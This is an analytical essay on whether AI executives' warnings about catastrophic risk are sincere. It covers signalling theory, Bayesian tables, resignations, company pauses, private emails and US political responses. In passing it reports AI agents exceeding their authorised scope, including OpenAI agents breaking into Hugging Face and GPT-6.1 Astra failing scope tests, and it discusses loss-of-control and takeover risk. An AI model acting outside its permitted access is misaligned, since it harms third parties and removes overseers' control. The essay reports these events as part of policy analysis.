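AI executives also want investors to think their technology is powerful and legislators to think it is safe. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a public statement to two audiences can be more believable than a private one to either, because a lie that pleases one audience may hurt the speaker with the other. An essay that anyone can read is therefore somewhat better evidence than the same warning given privately to investors.

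Actions can be better evidence than either. Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) explains why with a model in which employers can't tell which applicants are more productive. Some applicants produce 1 and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones only 0.5, because they find it easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else. A more productive applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than the 1 they would get without it. A less productive applicant would end up with only 0.5, so they don't get the education. Employers can then identify the more productive applicants by their diplomas, even if the education taught them nothing.

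Education works as a signal because it is more expensive for one group than for the other. If it were equally expensive for everyone, it would not distinguish them. Similarly, a costly signal of sincerity is an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe the warning. A six-week delay costs Anthropic about the same whether or not Amodei is sincere. But if he is sincere, he gets a smaller chance of disaster as well as the publicity, while a cynic gets only the publicity. The delay therefore distinguishes the two only if it costs more than the publicity is worth.

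### How much a warning should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If *S* means that the danger is serious and *A* is the act someone observes, then

$$\frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(\text{not }S\mid A)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not }S)}\times\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(A\mid \text{not }S)}.$$

Suppose you start out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 3 to 7. The probabilities in the table are invented.

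| What you observe | Chance of it if the danger is serious | Chance of it if not | Your new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive warns the public | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| An executive who would warn in either case does so | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% |
| An employee you picked in advance resigns and warns | 0.05 | 0.01 | 68% |

Even if the strategic-motive argument is completely right about an executive, it only makes his warning worthless as evidence. That moves you from the first row to the second, back to 30 per cent but no lower. A reader who decides that the danger is probably invented because someone with a product to sell warned about it has overcorrected.

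The 68 per cent applies only if the person who resigns was picked in advance, which isn't true of real resignations such as Jacob Coxon's. Mowshowitz takes a headcount of about 5,300 from Anthropic's prospectus. At the rates in the table, 265 of them would resign and warn if the danger were serious and 53 if it weren't. You would expect to hear of at least one either way, so you would learn almost nothing from hearing of one.

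Those rates are far too high for a real company. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5,000 instead, about five people would resign and warn if the danger were serious, and about one if it weren't. The chance of at least one such resignation is then 99.5 per cent in the first case and 65 per cent in the second. Hearing only that somebody has resigned raises your belief from 30 to 39 per cent, no more than the executive's warning did. The exact number of resignations is much more informative:

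| Employees out of 5,300 who resign and warn | Your new belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 5 | 95% |

A single resignation would be reassuring here, since a serious danger should have produced several. The percentages are only illustrative, because the true rates are unknown and colleagues influence each other. Five people who leave together after one meeting are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Anthropic also attracts people who were already worried about AI, and they might resign in alarm whether or not the danger is real. But the correction applies to any dramatic departure, and judging how much a departure shows would require knowing how many people leave each company over safety and how many could have.

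### Resignations and signatures

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving the company early. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Fortune (2026) takes this as proof that he was willing to lose money for what he said he believed.

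Nobody has published the size of his grant. If it was worth $2 million over four years, which is a guess, waiting two more months until November would have secured him $250,000. He also gave up a salary. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. These are large sums for one person, though a researcher with Coxon's experience could probably find other well-paid work.

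He still owns shares in OpenAI, where he used to work. A general slump in AI would cost him money, which makes his warning more credible, although he might gain if customers left Anthropic for OpenAI. The obvious alternative motive is fame, since he has become a leading voice for regulation, but it is a weak explanation for the resignation itself because a little-known engineer could hardly have counted on 100 million views.

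Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believes his own warning, and perhaps of the mood among his colleagues, but he isn't revealing misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. He also says AI executives understate their fear in public. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes a post in which he writes that many of them choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express the same fear as he does in private. This is the opposite of what the critics suspect, and outsiders can't check it without private records.

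Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified alongside Coxon in New York. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon volunteered, while the other two were under subpoena. Kokotajlo probably took the biggest financial risk of the three. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, and he expected this to cost him shares worth, by his account, about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

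Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, but he left Google because it had signed a Pentagon deal that he said contained no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying. His resignation is therefore not evidence about loss of control. Axios notes that other Google researchers have resigned over safety after years of work. Their shares had presumably vested by then, so leaving cost them less.

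Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon without leaving his job at Anthropic. Anthropic gives similar warnings, so he probably risked less than he would have at a company that denied the danger. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that Hubinger's figure for the probability of extinction is a personal estimate and that other serious researchers put it far lower, some at effectively zero.

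The objection that one case proves little applies less to the employees' letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,000 people at AI companies asked for a way to slow down. But signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and each extra name makes it harder for an employer to punish anyone. The signers are a large group, but they would be a minority of Anthropic's staff even if they had all worked there. They may also have wanted a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction. Coxon told the council that at the end of his time at Anthropic he was trying to "automate" himself, and people who are building their own replacements may want more time. However, many of the signers own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

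### Pauses, delays and a withdrawn pledge

The main risk for a company that goes slowly is losing ground to competitors. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, by Amodei's own account, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. The estimates below assume a lead of three months. They are upper limits, because a company that postpones one stage of training keeps doing research and selling its existing models.

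| What the company did in 2026 | Rough cost | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August | One-sixth of its lead | Repairing its security after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI stopped other training and tests of its most capable models with tools in September | Unknown, as it set no end date | Fear of liability for another break-in |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of one model until its successor is ready | Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions |
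| Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June | "A significant chunk" of its lead, according to Amodei | Fear of liability, and publicity for a powerful model |
| Anthropic postponed pre-training by at least six weeks in November | Almost half its lead | Protecting its trade secrets |

OpenAI's decisions are weak evidence of what its leaders believe about superintelligence. A management that cared only about lawsuits would also have stopped to fix the problem after OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such an agent is both a small-scale control problem and a bad product, so a company would make the same decision whether it feared losing control of AI or was only protecting its business. The decisions do show that OpenAI will give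 up some income when a danger is immediate and the company would get the blame.

Anthropic's November delay ought to be more informative because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside the company would know that it happened. Nobody else saw the original date or will see the training begin, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. The newsletter accepts that something was delayed, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It adds that Anthropic's current products arrived on schedule. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei first asked the industry to slow down, and two more models came out ten days before the shares began trading.

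Some of what Anthropic did with the time would make sense for any valuable company. Mathur reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built restricted computing clusters that make its models and methods harder to steal. Moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work is a little harder to explain commercially, though they are only about 2 per cent of the staff. Holding back Mythos for months was probably a greater sacrifice than the six-week delay, and Amodei gave his estimate of what it cost only in October, in a post on X. A company staging a publicity stunt would probably have publicised the cost sooner, although Anthropic's announcement in April that the model was too dangerous for the public had already attracted plenty of attention.

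The money Anthropic has raised and the contracts it has signed weigh against these restraints. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $131 billion of it, according to the figures in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and it sold another $81 billion of shares in November. It has also agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. A company that expected to stop training soon would try to avoid such terms. The spending averages roughly $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a week, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it trains on the computers. It could use them to serve customers instead, but the contracts still make a long pause more expensive than it would have been a year earlier.

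Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to what its models can do, used to commit it to pausing development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Transformer reported the change under the title *The end of voluntary pauses*. The original promise was weaker evidence of sincerity than it seemed in 2023, because it demanded little of the company when no model was close to triggering it, and breaking it brought no penalty except criticism.

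A cynic could also have kept the pledge and interpreted "adequate" generously, so Anthropic deserves a little credit for withdrawing it openly. The episode is still a reason to discount the company's newer promises. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice if that happens. Without a stated test, nobody outside Anthropic could show that it was time to stop.

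### Why a frightened company might keep racing

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Racing looks like proof of insincerity only if stopping alone would make people much safer. Suppose several companies are racing and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If one drops out and the others carry on, the chance falls to 19 per cent, but if they all slow down, it falls to 5 per cent. An executive who stops alone gives up his company to reduce the risk by one percentage point. He may even expect stopping to raise the risk, if he thinks his company is more careful than those that would take over its customers and staff. He could therefore be sincere in asking for a law that slows everyone while he keeps racing.

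This is a coordination problem, so racing is roughly what one would expect from both a sincere executive and a cynical one. They should react differently to a rule that binds everybody, and the lobbying record on such rules is mixed. The prospectus also fits this explanation. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but most of the pacing has to apply to the whole industry.

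But every company in the race can use this defence, and each company that joins makes it more convincing for the others. OpenAI's founders wanted to get ahead of Google, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues that by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic induces others to race as well. Coxon described to Axios what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pushing ahead. So an executive might believe the coordination story partly because it permits what he already wants to do. He would not be lying, but his judgement would be biased, and observers who ask only whether he is sincere will miss that.

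### What they wrote in private

Private records can show whether people say the same thing when they have no public to impress. The best collection so far comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he wrote that safety should be a first-class requirement of the project that became OpenAI. This matches what he was publishing that year.

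In the same June email, Altman suggested waiting until the project was under way to release an open letter on regulation, with a message that starting the project had made him think about what constraints the world needed. So he seems to have cared about the subject and also planned how the warning would look. His emails were partly a sales pitch too, since Musk was afraid of AI and Altman wanted his help. Altman also evidently saw the conflict of interest that critics complain about now, because he proposed paying researchers in shares of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built.

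By 2017, OpenAI's founders were afraid of each other. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". The email is evidence that they were sincerely alarmed about powerful AI, but the danger they had in mind was a person using it to become a dictator.

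Brockman's notes to himself are more revealing because he didn't write them for anyone else to read. In September 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Fortune (2026). That November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, and afterwards Brockman expressed doubt in his notes about saying they were committed to this. The judge quoted the notes when she sent the case to trial. They are good evidence that he wanted to be rich and that he privately doubted an assurance he had just helped to give. They don't show what he thought about loss of control, which he could have feared while also wanting to be rich.

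Amodei's private notes from his years at OpenAI suggest that his warnings are sincere. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the New Yorker's account of how Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during negotiations with Microsoft. At the top was a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was about to build human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger, which he thought betrayed most of the charter. By this account, Altman denied that the clause existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman doesn't remember this. Anthropic did not yet exist, so Amodei can't have been advertising it. However, the account comes from Amodei, who now competes with Altman.

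Tech Brew, also citing the New Yorker, reports that Amodei wrote "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", and that a memo by Sutskever listed "Lying" first among Altman's habits. These are accusations from people who had fallen out with him. If they are fair, Altman's assurances about his own company are weaker evidence, and his warnings about the technology have to be judged by other people's findings. An OpenAI representative replied "That's not, like, a thing" when the New Yorker asked to interview the company's researchers on existential safety.

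A leak in October 2026 made it possible to compare Anthropic's private and public positions too. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill that the company had been showing to congressional staff. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Within days of the leak, an Anthropic policy official said the company would change the language on state laws. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei publicly asked for a regulator with wider powers and for states to remain free to go further in most areas. Either the criticism changed Anthropic's mind, or the company had been prepared to accept less in private than it asked for in public.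 A second draft of the bill would help show which explanation is right.

None of these records shows an executive privately dismissing a danger he warns about in public, which would be the best evidence for the cynical view. But the emails from the lawsuit are mostly about OpenAI's early years, and the two sides chose which ones to emphasise. No comparable collection exists from inside Anthropic or Google for the period of the recent warnings.

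### Sincerity and the right to make the rules

Several critics of the companies no longer dispute that the warnings are sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He also cited the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried. Shapira thought this made the company hypocritical, because its example makes building AI look acceptable for everyone.

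Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, though he doesn't say the same of Altman or Musk. But he thinks people predictably compromise their good intentions when a great deal of money is involved, and that Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He therefore thinks it would be a mistake to give the company the power to shape the rules for its own industry, however honest its leaders are.

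Karpf's example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Without that threat, he expects something more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the misleading accounts of a valuable client, the energy company Enron, before both collapsed. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn for similar work, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, but the money to match the engineers' salaries will probably come from Anthropic's investors. A levy on the industry could fund good salaries without relying on investors, but the government would have to impose it.

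In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) would rather see strict enforcement of rules that hold companies liable when their products hack websites. He expects companies to slow down voluntarily to avoid being fined out of existence. Such enforcement would probably have made OpenAI more careful in July. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a firm worth $1.5 trillion caused $15 trillion of damage, the courts could recover at most a tenth, so the firm would have little financial reason to worry about the rest. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability alone isn't enough.

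Karpf published both pieces in September, when Amodei was still relying heavily on voluntary commitments. In November, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and asked for evaluators backed by the force of law. Both now agree that the government has to do the enforcing, but Karpf would still not want Anthropic to write the first draft.

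## How Washington judges the warnings

Karpf and Amodei both want the government to enforce limits on AI companies, but many of the officials who would have to enforce them suspect that the companies are asking for limits out of self-interest. These officials disagree about how the companies would benefit.

### Suspicion from Vance to Trump

At a Senate hearing in July 2024, before he became vice-president, JD Vance worried that Congress would write rules under pressure from large AI companies and end up helping them at consumers' expense. He made a similar argument at an international summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is a sensible question about any rule, but the answer wouldn't settle whether the danger is real. Vance showed little interest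 in that, telling the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general whether European governments and a British research group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, were influencing American AI policy without registering as foreign agents. The following May, as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, he argued that America would beat China by innovating faster and would lose if it copied European rules. By September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, even Cruz wanted some guardrails.

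In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and regulatory capture. He was replying to an essay that Anthropic's Jack Clark had just published, which compared people who think about AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but with AI, Clark wrote, the light reveals real creatures. A week later Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would make no sense to harm them. This is true of start-ups that build products on Claude, but those that train their own models are competitors, and Sacks could reply that Anthropic would welcome their failure.

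President Trump went much further on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay. He posted that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also wrote, without offering evidence, that people who warned about AI were working for others who "do not have the best interests of the United States in mind", in a post that Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* quotes.

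Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to mock their business sense, but his question undermines the argument that the companies have a strategic motive. If the rules would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies can't be seeking them for profit. Sacks, by contrast, says that large laboratories could easily afford the rules and small ones couldn't. Both men could be right only if they had different rules in mind.

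### Bessent's and Johnson's objections

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a third theory, that the companies want protection from lawsuits. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he told a House committee on 15 September that they were asking for a liability exemption, and that the best safeguard was to hold them responsible for what they build. He repeated the charge on television a week later. In The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026), he describes a company that sees a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and wants a liability shield. He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

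Bessent's charge doesn't fit Amodei's plan. As FedScoop notes, Amodei asked in his September essay for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This would apparently let competitors talk to each other without breaking competition law, and it wouldn't protect Anthropic from lawsuits by victims of an accident. His November plan would also keep companies liable for negligence. Bessent has a better case against OpenAI, which had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

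*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) summarises an interview in which Bessent also refused to let the government take the blame for the companies' systems. He wants OpenAI's managers to answer for the attack on Hugging Face, and said legal consequences were "exactly what I think we need". But he sees no need for the government to slow anyone down, because the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to". The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'* reports that Sacks had already told them to "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves, and doubted that their motives were "purely altruistic". Neither man addressed the companies' main reason for wanting a law, which is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others.

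In early October Bessent complained that some people in the industry raised alarms without offering solutions, which he didn't consider leadership (金融界, *美财长贝森特批评Anthropic、OpenAI等风险警告*, 2026). Amodei had offered three steps three weeks earlier, though Bessent could fairly have called them vague.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said that President Trump, in using the word "hoax," was only denying that everyone would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. If so, Trump and Amodei disagree less than it seems, since a swarm of agents could cripple the internet and leave almost everyone alive. But Johnson opposed an emergency session of Congress, saying "we will lose the race to China" if legislators rush.

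### Legislators who take the danger seriously

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, has attacked billionaires for decades, but he accepts the AI billionaires' warnings about the danger. According to The Blaze, he proposed in early September to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier models. The government would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that existed. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic and OpenAI could not carry out their business plans under such a law, so it is hard to see how their warnings served them in this case.

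Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, believes the danger is real and is suspicious of the companies. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced systems through federal tests, including for loss of control, before release. A year later Axios reported that Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. An inquiry is more useful than debating whether Altman is sincere, because it can establish facts that a company would rather keep private.

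Other critics distrust both the executives who warn about AI and those who say there is nothing to worry about. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told people not to trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but to take seriously that their technology is dangerous. She wants strict rules on both existing and future harms, written with advice from independent experts. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has called AI's risks overblown. Just after senators questioned him about how restricted chips might have reached China, Senator Elizabeth Warren said his conduct showed why Congress can't leave technology executives to police themselves, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

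The opponents of regulation have money at stake too. Trump's 2026 financial disclosures show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies with AI projects, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. These purchases give him an interest in fast growth, just as Amodei's shares give Amodei an interest in Anthropic, but they don't show that Trump is wrong about the danger.

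### How companies promoted the race with China

Trump, Sacks and Johnson all use China as a reason to reject limits, and technology companies spent years giving them that reason. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of an AI race to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon found the fear useful:

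- In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman urged American intelligence officials to put billions of public money into OpenAI, because China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind China.
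- In 2024 a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for told Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan, including in its requests for faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules.

Military suppliers benefited from the argument that America must beat China in AI. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI, and his company received a Defense Department contract worth $249 million in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 that called for a trillion-dollar programme to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

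Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the race. It also discloses an interest of its own. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), worries about catastrophic risks from AI, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. But most of the account rests on testimony, advertisements and policy papers that readers can look up.

Amodei also promoted the race, but in support of a different policy. In 2024 he wrote that democracies should build powerful AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in the United States and China, recalls a 2026 interview in which Amodei and Hassabis said they would like to slow down but couldn't because China wouldn't. He calls the argument "complete BS".

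In September Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", while Johnson and Trump answered the executives' call for a slowdown much as OpenAI had once answered calls for regulation. This makes it harder to believe that the warnings are part of a long-term strategy, because a company planning to ask for limits would have been foolish to spend the previous decade persuading Washington that limits help China.

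### Whether the race is a good reason not to slow down

The competition may still be real, whoever promoted the idea. Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and by some measures just as capable, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* notes. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models by training their own models on the outputs of Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. Even Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real, although he thinks the loudest advocates of a decisive race are laboratories and investors who want light regulation and public money.

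Graylin disputes that slowing down would mean losing. He points out that Chinese companies have kept up even though China regulates AI heavily and its internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release. This is a good answer to people who say any regulation would be fatal. It is weaker support for pacing, because those checks cover political messaging as well as safety and come at the end of development, whereas Amodei wants limits on the training itself.

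The effect of a slowdown also depends on the size of the American lead. Graylin puts the lead at two to three months, down from more than a year, so a two-month delay would use up at least two-thirds of it. If the lead is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, the same delay would use up at most a third. Graylin's figure therefore strengthens the case against a slowdown, unless one also accepts his view that a short lead is worth very little. He argues that the race has no finish line, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

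Graylin also thinks that part of the contest is closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best together but one who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. He thinks Washington has misunderstood this, since officials tend to assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

A small example shows what decides between the two. Suppose each country gets 10 if both slow down. A country that races alone gains 5 from its lead, and the other loses 5. The first country to race also creates a danger of losing control of AI, which lowers both countries' payoffs by the same amount. If the second country races too, each payoff falls by another 2.

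| Cost of the danger from the first racer | Your choice | Your result if the other slows down | Your result if the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slow down | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | Race | 12 | 5 |
| 7 | Slow down | 10 | −2 |
| 7 | Race | 8 | 1 |

If the harm from AI is set at 3, a country does better by racing whatever the other does. If it is set at 7, each country would rather slow down, provided the other does too. The argument from China therefore depends partly on how dangerous AI is, and an official who thinks the danger is a hoax will see a race. But in both cases a country should race if it expects the other to race. So Sacks's remark that China is "very unlikely" to join an agreement is a more serious objection than anything he says about Amodei's motives, and a promise that nobody could verify wouldn't answer it.

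### What the companies promised on 29 September

Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the companies and the administration set dates for its four commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

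| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and keep it from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees the rest | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

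The accord's first commitment, as published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits the companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That describes what went wrong in July quite closely. Whatever Trump thinks about robots taking over, he signed a document that treats agents exceeding their instructions as a real problem.

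The accord is a very weak means of enforcement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies will meet among themselves to set standards. The four commitments do not require them to delay or stop training a model, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators. If the companies issued their warnings to obtain a law that would cripple smaller rivals, they gained very little. The signatories did agree that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

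### Between the accord and the new Congress

In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work so that America stays ahead (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the force had adopted its charter. The force started on a 120-day schedule and told laboratories to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). This is close to Bessent's position that the companies should be responsible and that there should be no slowdown.

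The administration has also been stricter than Trump's posts suggest. It temporarily banned one of Anthropic's advanced models, and Trump boasted in September that he had stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Graylin recalls that the Commerce Department acted within days of an executive order that was supposed to be voluntary. Officials evidently think some models are dangerous enough to block, even if they reject the companies' explanation of the danger.

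Officials could also test one warning on its merits. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that experts considered the attack impractical because it needs so much computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. The National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades, while the White House said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The statements differ in tone, but both address the finding itself, which is easier to assess than what Anthropic hoped to gain by announcing it.

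The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Because the question combined the two, it doesn't show how many voters were worried about losing control of AI and how many about their electricity bills. Members of both parties have formed a House caucus on AI safety, which plans to investigate AI failures quickly and tell Congress what caused them.

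*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under discussion by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
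| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Approved independent organisations | Approved independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Meet government safety standards before release or internal use | Get approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

SAFE comes closest to what Amodei requested. It would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require human oversight of AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. The liability clause would be a good test of Bessent's theory, because a company that mainly wanted a liability shield would have to oppose it.

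The revised FRONTIER Act has lost the formal support of its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Even if every Democrat supported it, any of the three bills would need at least four Republican votes to get past a filibuster in the new Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and, with every member voting, about 31 House Republicans. Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, so if it passed in June 2027, they would apply from December 2028, more than a year after the date by which Amodei fears a swarm could take over the internet.

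## The call for limits on China and Beijing's response

None of these bills could stop a company from training a model in China. Amodei tried to address this in his September essay by asking for limits on Chinese developers too. State media and many technologists in China concluded that those limits were the essay's real purpose.

### What Amodei asked for

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Amodei's request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". The equipment matters because a country that has it can eventually make its own chips. Amodei also wanted the government to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. A ban on selling chips doesn't stop a company in Beijing from renting them in Southeast Asia, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's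 Rise As AI Superpower* calls this a harder loophole to close.

Amodei's second request was to prevent "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries". In distillation, a developer uses its best model to train a smaller and cheaper one. This is legitimate, but Amodei objected to competitors using the developer's model this way without permission. He also wanted American companies to slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, and the American government to seek an agreement with Beijing that both sides could verify.

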